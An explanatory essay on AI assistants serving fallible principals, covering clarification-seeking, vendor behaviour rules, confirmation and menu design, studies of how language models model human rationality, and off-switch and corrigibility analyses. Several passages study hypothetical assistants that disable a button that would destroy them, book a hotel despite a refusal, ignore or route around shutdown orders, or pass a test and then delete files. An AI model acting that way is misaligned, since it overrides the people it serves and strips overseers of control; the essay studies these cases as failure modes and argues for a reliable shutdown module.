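The fixed reward values also set a threshold for asking. If the chance that a request is ambiguous is *q*, asking earns 0.3*q* − 0.3(1 − *q*) on average and answering directly earns −0.3*q*, so the timing reward favours asking whenever *q* is above one third. The threshold is the same for a harmless lookup and an irreversible deletion. That may be acceptable for questions about tables, but an agent that can delete files needs a threshold that depends on the stakes. The simulated user also knew the right answer and gave it accurately, so the training did not teach the model that a user's answer can be wrong.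 Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the method with less reliable users.

A simulated user can also be too helpful. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, found that a model learns to ask vague questions if the simulated user reveals the goal in reply to them. Their simulated user gives details only when the question is specific and relevant. They trained a separate model to ask questions on behalf of agents doing customer-service tasks. Across five agents, it raised the success rate by 3.7% while adding an average of 0.3 steps. In another test, they rewarded questions that a language model judged to be good, and the agent's success rate was 13.2%, compared with 15.4% without any questions.

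An agent also needs to know what it is unsure about. If someone asks for "a shirt" without giving a size, only they can supply it, but choosing among fifty shirts that fit the description is up to the agent. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) prompts agents to report these two kinds of doubt separately and makes them ask when doubt about the request passes a threshold. On household tasks, half of which were deliberately underspecified, this improved a combined measure of missed and needless questions by 73% over agents that reported a single confidence figure. The method needs no training, but it depends on the model's own estimate of its doubt, and models tend to be overconfident.

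### Instructions from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behavior, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such errors, OpenAI tells its models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask "as appropriate". This resembles the value-of-information rule, except that the model has to judge the stakes and the inconvenience of asking for itself.

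According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, models that act for users should fill in missing details themselves, rather than ask about every gap, while carefully controlling the side effects. OpenAI added rules for this in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Models should prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones. In the example of the two reports, the assistant could move the January file to a recycle bin. If a wrong guess then loses 5 instead of 100, guessing is worth +5.5, which is better than asking when the loss from asking is more than 3.

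Another rule from September 2025 allows the model to act only within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. The model can't treat a user's silence alone about the billing records as permission to open them. But because agreement can be implicit, the model still has to decide what the user would have agreed to. When AM-Bench's instructions left out the constraints, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models finished more tasks than they did with complete instructions, but broke a restriction in every task they finished. An update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which would cover some mistaken instructions as well as incomplete ones.

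Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, uses the word "principals" for Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the people who use those products. Anthropic or the operator may therefore have already filled a gap in a user's request. If an employee asks for a customer list and the operator's standing instructions put billing records off limits, Claude doesn't need to ask the employee whether to include them. Anthropic also writes guidelines on matters such as connecting Claude to other tools, because Claude often lacks the necessary context by default. Claude doesn't have to ask or guess if someone foresaw the need for this context and supplied it in advance.

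### Confirmations, short menus and commitments

In the example of the two reports, the assistant compared the person's answer with its own guess about what they wanted. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an assistant that makes no such guesses. It tries to keep people able to achieve a wide range of goals, whichever ones they have. To do this, it needs only a model of how a person would act if they had each goal, including the mistakes they would make.

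Let *C_g* be the probability that the person would achieve goal *g*, reduced a little for every step of delay. The person's power is then

$$I=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

Someone who can choose with certainty among eight outcomes has a power of 3. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so a few goals the person can reliably achieve give more power than many they would probably miss. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2.

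Asking for confirmation follows from this formula. Suppose a person wants either A or B and gives the wrong reply at each step with probability ε. The assistant has to decide how many confirmations to require before it obeys an order. If the person fails to confirm, they start again. With each step of delay reducing the value by 1%, the best number of confirmations is:

| Chance of a wrong reply | Best number of confirmations |
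|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 1 |
| 30% | 2 |
| 48% | 1 |

At a 10% error rate, a single confirmation raises the person's chance of getting what they want, after allowing for delay, from 89% to 96%. When errors become very common, the best number of confirmations falls again, because people too often fail to confirm orders they meant. Since this assistant has no guess of its own, it can only compare the person's replies with each other, and it fails if the person repeats the same confusion.

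The same formula limits how many options the assistant should offer. If a noisily rational person must find the option they want in a menu, the best number of options is about (*e*^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is six, but the person would then pick the one they wanted only 60% of the time, which seems low for someone who knows what they want. Raising ζ to 3 reduces the menu to three options and raises the success rate to 79%.

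An assistant has reason to make binding commitments more because people are uncertain how it will behave than because they make mistakes. Heitzig and Potham prove that even a perfectly rational person gains power when the assistant commits in advance to how it will react to each order, because the person can then plan around those reactions.

Heitzig and Potham worked out these results for small theoretical cases and have not yet tested them with people. One result would worry anyone who wants the final say over such an assistant. In most cases the assistant would let a person pause it, since the loss of its help would be temporary, but would disable a button that destroyed it permanently.

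## Must the assistant be more rational than the person it helps?

An assistant that books a different train from the one its principal ordered, or asks whether she is sure, seems to need better judgement than she has. The argument for this has three premises:

1. To help a fallible person, an assistant must recognise her errors.
2. To recognise an error, it must know the better choice.
3. To know the better choice, it must be more rational than she is.

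If all three were true, an assistant less rational than the person it helps would be useless, and a useful one would have little reason to listen to her. But the argument combines four things that an assistant can have separately: the ability to predict an error, the ability to correct it, knowledge of what she wants, and the standing to call her choice an error.

### Correcting errors without better judgement

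Suppose a traveller names the hotel she prefers 80% of the time and otherwise slips at random. Her assistant asks on three separate days and books the hotel she names most often. All three answers are right 51% of the time and exactly two are right 38% of the time, so the booking is right about 90% of the time. With five answers, it is right about 94% of the time. The assistant corrects her slips by counting her answers, even though it has no opinion about hotels and couldn't have chosen one itself.

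An assistant must be more reliable than its principal to improve her results by overriding her, but a less reliable assistant can still help by asking her to look again. Suppose there are two hotels, she orders the right one 80% of the time, the assistant guesses the right one 70% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of hers. If it books its own guess, she gets the right hotel less often than if it obeys. Instead, it can book her order when its guess matches, which happens 62% of the time. When they differ, it can ask her to look again and follow her second answer. She then gets the right hotel 86% of the time, without the assistant ever overruling her.

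Both methods need her errors to be random. If misleading noise ratings draw her to the wrong hotel 60% of the time, the majority of three answers is right only 35% of the time, and the majority of eleven only 25%. Majority voting amplifies the effect of a systematic bias, so correcting one requires a standard from outside the choices themselves. For the student who expects every paper to take two weeks, a list of how long the last five took is enough. If they took four weeks on average, the assistant can correct for the planning fallacy by doubling the student's estimate.

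### Noticing that something is wrong

An assistant can also recognise an error without knowing the better choice. If two people add up the same column and get different totals, at least one of them is wrong, though the totals don't show which. If a traveller going to a Saturday wedding asks for a flight that lands on Sunday, the assistant can see the problem from the two dates alone. It may not know which flight she should take, since that depends on price, airports and how early she is willing to get up, but it can point out the conflict and let her pick another.

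This works when a choice breaks a condition the assistant knows about. A choice that is only worse than some alternative is harder to judge. If her flight lands on Friday but a cheaper and faster one leaves an hour later, the assistant has to know about the other flight and how she weighs price against time. Even then, she may not have made an error, because she may have taken the first acceptable flight to avoid spending time comparing fares.

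### Knowing more about one decision

When the assistant must know the better choice, it may know it because it has a fact the person lacks, not because it reasons better. In the game that Garber and colleagues analysed, a perfectly rational person can't tell whether a piece of code suits her computer, because only the assistant has seen which version the code is for. Similarly, a smoke alarm in the kitchen helps a chemistry professor who is in another room.

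The assistant only has to be better than its principal at the decision at hand, but it has to know which decisions it makes better. Suppose the principal is right 80% of the time about both dates and hotels, while the assistant, which can read her calendar, is right 95% of the time about dates and 60% about hotels. Average accuracy falls to 77.5% if the assistant takes over both kinds of decision, but rises to 87.5% if it takes over only the dates. An assistant that knew only how it compared overall would not know to leave the hotels to her.

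### Predicting an error

Predicting someone's mistake can take less work than avoiding it. Suppose a chess player considers every line three moves deep, counting both sides' moves, and walks into a trap that closes on the fifth. With 30 legal moves at each turn, looking three moves ahead means searching 27,000 lines, and looking five ahead means searching about 24 million. A program can predict her move by searching the same 27,000 lines she did, but it would have to search the 24 million to see that the move is a mistake. It can therefore predict her error without recognising it, using about 900 times less work.

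*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* turns this idea into a method. A person's *inference budget* is how long they plan before they act. The method treats this budget as varying from one decision to the next within a range typical of the person, and infers that range and the person's rewards together from their actions. It can consider every possible budget in a single long planning run, because a planner that runs for twenty steps passes through the state it would have reached after five.

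The first test used simulated walkers in mazes with five exits. Some looked only one step ahead and others up to twenty. The method predicted 44% of their next moves and estimated almost exactly how far ahead each one looked. The noisy-rationality formula predicted 20%, and its estimates of β hardly differed between the most short-sighted and most far-sighted walkers. Real people were a harder test, because the researchers had built the walkers to fit the method. On records of human chess games, the method predicted 44.2% of moves, only slightly more than a rival that adjusted a different setting of the same search program (43.8%) or imitation without any search (42.1%). The estimated budgets were more interesting than the accuracy, because they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for each move.

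An assistant could use such an estimate to decide where help is worth giving. In the paper's illustration, someone prefers an orange star to a blue one but settles for the blue one whenever the route to the orange one is hard to work out. A hint to turn right at the start would be enough to get them to the orange one. But the saving in effort is limited. The chess program first had to learn from about six million moves how people evaluate positions, and an assistant that plans less far ahead than its principal would have to plan as far as she does to simulate her.

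### What she wants, and what counts as an error

A strong chess engine would be a poor assistant to a mother who is playing badly on purpose so that her seven-year-old can win. It would correctly identify her weak moves but wrongly treat them as mistakes, and searching deeper wouldn't help. Someone has to tell the assistant the purpose of the game or build in the normative assumptions that behaviour alone can't provide.

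Even when the assistant knows a person's purpose, it still needs a standard for deciding which of her choices are errors. This question arises in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which compares language models with people on three psychological tests. The study tested 360 people, 120 on each test, and five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Most of the models did better than the people on each test.

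In one test, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and the player guesses the colour of that box and bets some of their points on the guess. All the models nearly always picked the more common colour, but people often failed to do so when the numbers of red and blue boxes were close to equal. Picking the rarer colour is an error by almost any standard, because it lowers the chance of winning whatever the size of the bet.

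The stakes are less clear. With six boxes of one colour and four of the other, people staked about a quarter of their points, and they staked more as the odds improved. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini staked about 90% whatever the odds. If a right guess wins the stake and a wrong one loses it, staking 90 points out of 100 gains 18 on average at six to four, and staking 25 gains only 5. But the bigger stake also brings a 40% chance of losing nearly everything. Li and colleagues measured the models against a strategy that maximises average winnings, and by that standard the people were too timid. Someone who hates losing most of her points is only cautious. (GPT-4o, which staked moderately, finished level with the people, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most cautious model, finished below them.)

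An assistant that judged a person's bets by average winnings would correct both her guesses and her stakes. It would be right to correct the guesses, because she would take them back once she saw the odds. The assistant is entitled to correct a choice because she would take it back, not because it calculates better than she does.

### Language models that expect too much of people

Whether or not an assistant needs to be more rational than its principal, the evidence on language models suggests that greater rationality isn't enough, because a system can choose well and still be wrong about how people choose.

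Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, took 9,831 problems from a large collection of human choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10, and asked models what a person would choose. The models reasoned step by step before answering. The table gives correlations, where 1 means that two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

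| | Match with always choosing the higher average payoff | Match with people's real choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | |

GPT-4o's predictions were much closer than Llama 3 70B's to the ideal chooser's choices, but no closer to people's. GPT-4 Turbo predicted people's choices nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.60, when it answered without reasoning first, but it made a different kind of error and seems to have ignored the probabilities in some problems. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make the same predictions about monkeys, its answers were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

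Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. In an earlier psychology experiment, participants had ranked 47 choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For instance, taking that sweet over a bag of two others suggests a stronger liking than taking it when nothing else was on offer. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with the participants' at 0.97. Both sets of rankings were close to what one would infer by assuming that the chooser was nearly rational, although the gambles show that people don't choose that way themselves.

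People expect too much rationality of each other, and the models do too. This makes the fault hard to find by asking people whether a model understands them, because observers will find a model perceptive if it interprets choices as they do. An assistant with this fault would mistake its principal's biases for preferences, and it wouldn't warn her about a bad deal because it would expect her to notice.

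These experiments date from spring 2024, and companies have since replaced all the models tested. Gambles are also a narrow test, since a formula gives the ideal answer.

### Newer models

Later studies mostly look at what models choose themselves, which is a weaker guide to what they expect of people. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared how 20 models and 360 people chose between gambles. The choices of models trained to reason at length, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, had a correlation of 0.86 or more with those of a player who always takes the higher average payoff. For people the correlation was 0.14. The researchers think it is so low because they picked gambles that bring out people's departures from that rule. Of the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 was closest to people, at only 0.42.

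Models behave differently when no formula gives the answer. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between standard and premium versions of 100 products. A sentence before each question framed the purchase as either a treat or a routine replacement. Every model chose the premium version more often after the treat framing, on average more than twice as often. The effect didn't reliably shrink in larger models, and step-by-step reasoning didn't remove it.

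People shift in the same direction. According to the theory that Sun and colleagues were testing, they do so because thinking of jam as a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. The researchers could measure this for ten of the models. Only 26% of the combinations of model and framing showed both changes, and 12% showed the opposite of both. The models reached human-looking choices by some other route. (Sun and colleagues compared them with the theory and with earlier studies, not with people who answered the same questions.)

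The two studies fit together if models become more rational only where there is something to calculate. *Behavioral economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that as models grow, their answers become more like people's in tasks about preferences and often become rational in tasks about beliefs. An assistant that shops for someone will therefore calculate better than its principal, but her passing remark about deserving a reward may change which jam it buys, even though she may not have meant it as an instruction.

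### Learning about people from data about people

There is good evidence on the other side. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, asked GPT-4 to simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments with 469 measured effects. The simulated effects matched the real ones about as well as people's pooled forecasts did, even for studies unpublished when the model's training data ended, but they were systematically too large. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that four models made the same error as people, but less strongly, when forecasting demand in a stable market. People overreacted to random jumps with a strength of 0.59, on a scale where 0 is correct, and the models did so with strengths between 0.15 and 0.40.

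A model that is right about average effects over a population may be enough for a social scientist, but it can still be wrong about an assistant's one principal. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, therefore followed 591 people through several tasks each and tried to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. They scored the predictions by log loss, the same kind of score that Chan and colleagues used, where lower is better.

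The language model Qwen3 8B was used to predict people's choices in tasks where they learn by trial which option pays best. Its error score was 0.93, which rose to 1.68 with its reasoning mode switched on. Reasoning made the predictions worse in all 13 comparisons, for this model and for a larger one. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, which may explain part of the increase. A version that Asano and colleagues trained on people's actual choices scored 0.81, and the improvement depended on giving it the earlier behaviour of the person it was predicting.

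Studies of other tasks support a similar conclusion. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports that larger and newer models were no better at simulating how computer users behave, and that extended reasoning didn't help GPT-5. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 people, which improved its predictions about studies it had never seen.

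Training a model on people's choices doesn't always help it with new tasks. According to *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), Centaur, a model trained on choices from many psychology experiments, did little better than chance on a new task about gathering evidence, and no better than similar models without the training.

An ideally rational assistant would hold accurate beliefs about people, including the belief that they misjudge gambles, so these findings don't show that rationality itself is an obstacle to understanding people. The models' choices improved more than their beliefs about people did. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers treat meeting people's expectations and reproducing their behaviour as separate aims, and perhaps train separate models for them. An assistant for a fallible person would need to do some of both, because it should calculate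 the odds correctly and expect that she won't.

### What the deference theorem assumes about the assistant

The assistant has faults too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistant never does worse by letting a rational principal decide, provided she knows how much she values the proposed action. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the theorem also makes strong assumptions about the assistant. It must maximise expected reward, be certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability, and learn the principal's real preferences from her decision.

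Neth's main example is a hotel whose value to the traveller could be anything from −10 to 90, all equally likely as far as the assistant knows. Booking it at once is worth 40 on average. Waiting for an answer that is always right is worth 40.5, because the traveller stops the one booking in ten that she would regret. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, the assistant does better to book without asking, for the same reason that a confident assistant could overrule the principal in the flight example. Neth also shows that an assistant that does ask may still book after a refusal. Suppose 2% of answers are misleading and she says no. The assistant now thinks there is a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. A hotel she likes is worth 45 on average and one she dislikes loses 5, so booking is still worth 2.8 and the assistant books despite her refusal.

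Valuing someone's answer as information is therefore different from deferring to her. Whether ignoring her serves her depends on the *prior*, the assistant's belief before she answers. If the prior is accurate, the assistant is right to book. If it isn't, the assistant has explained away a refusal that should have warned it. The off-switch game was appealing partly because designers wouldn't have to write down the correct reward function, since an uncertain assistant would defer. Neth argues that if the principal is fallible, designers have to write down the correct prior instead, which is presumably just as hard.

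Designers could try to make the assistant ignore the possibility of misleading answers. Neth thinks this would severely impair it in tasks that need an accurate picture of people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy. An assistant that can't account for its principal misspeaking also couldn't help her when she does.

The assumption that the assistant updates exactly by the rules of probability is no safer, because doing so is intractable in general and real systems approximate. An assistant that knows it may mishandle an answer has a reason not to ask. In the hotel example, a perfectly reliable answer adds 0.5, but a 2% chance that the assistant will mishandle the answer and drop a booking worth about 40 creates an expected loss of about 0.8. Neth argues more generally that for any chance of updating wrongly, there is some decision in which an assistant that maximises expected reward should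 refuse free information.

Assistants that give extra weight to bad outcomes can also turn down free information because it might mislead them. Designers have reasons to want that kind of caution. For example, planning for the worst case kept the robot in *Inverse Reward Design* out of the lava.

An assistant could violate all these assumptions slightly and still defer almost every time. Neth replies that nobody has shown this to be likely, given how often people send misleading signals about what they want, and that a single failure may be enough to cause irreversible harm. He borrows an example from Stuart Russell, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. An assistant confident enough in the plan might carry it out without asking.

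### When the reward function itself is wrong

Neth's assistant is trying to serve its principal, but Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers one with a programming error in its reward function. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for the assistance game.) The principal is equally likely to be either of two kinds, and only the principal knows which. A safe act is worth 1 to both kinds. A risky act is worth 2 to one kind and −50 to the other. The principal recommends an act, and an assistant without the error learns from this which kind of principal it has.

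In one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus where there should be a minus. The faulty assistant doesn't know that it is faulty:

| | Safe act | Risky act, principal who benefits | Risky act, principal who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 2 | −50 |
| Faulty assistant's estimate | 1 | 2 | 54 |

The faulty assistant takes the risky act whatever the principal recommends, because it expects a payoff of at least 2. In 5% of cases the principal is the kind the act harms, and the loss of 50 lowers the game's average value by 2.5. The other cases can't make up for this, since no one can gain more than 2. Even a principal who always gives the right order averages about −1 and would be better off without an assistant.

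Adding a shutdown option doesn't help. Suppose the principal can order the assistant to stop after it has started on the risky act but before any harm is done. The assistant treats the order as evidence about which kind of principal it has. But it expects to get 2 from continuing with one kind and 54 with the other, and 0 from stopping, so it would continue whatever it learned about the principal. The assistant's reasoning is flawless, but as Carey notes, the deference theorem and the proof that the autonomy advantage is never negative both require it to have the right beliefs about the reward.

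Carey then changes only the assistant's code, so that it stops whenever it receives a shutdown order, without weighing whether it should. The principal can now recommend the safe act every time and order a shutdown if the assistant does anything else. She gains 1 in the 90% of cases where the assistant works and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9.

The repair fails if the assistant can avoid the point where the principal could stop it. A faulty assistant never sees a good reason to be shut down, but it knows that people sometimes give a wrong order. So it takes a route where nobody can stop it by mistake, and the loss of 50 returns. Carey tries two ways of changing its incentives. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes working assistants shut down too, and the game is then worth nothing. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by carrying on should make it indifferent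 to the button, but then small incentives determine what it does. It leaves the button alone if avoiding it wastes a little effort, but avoids it if it can gain slightly by using the button's hardware for something else.

Tests of the assistant's model can also miss this kind of fault. In the ten-order test by Milli and colleagues, the assistant obeys at first and checks whether its model would have predicted the orders. Carey imagines an assistant that can't tell two acts apart. Suppose it treats "archive" and "delete" as the same act and always deletes when it acts on its own. If its principal orders it to archive one file after another, it predicts every order correctly, passes the test, and then starts deleting files.

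Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being right. He argues for a small, simple module that watches for shutdown orders and overrides everything else, with code short enough for people to verify rigorously. Even when the assistant's reward function and prior are badly wrong, it should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks such assistants are feasible within the framework of assistance games but doesn't construct one. Later, Nayebi and Benavoli et al. tried something similar by proposing to rank deference above the task.

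An assistant with a hard-wired stop also obeys mistaken orders to stop, as with the toddler in the car. In Carey's game those mistakes do little harm. The principal who earns 0.9 only has to notice that the assistant isn't doing what she recommended and tell it to stop. She doesn't have to understand what went wrong inside it or judge the risky act correctly, so she could be much less rational than the assistant.
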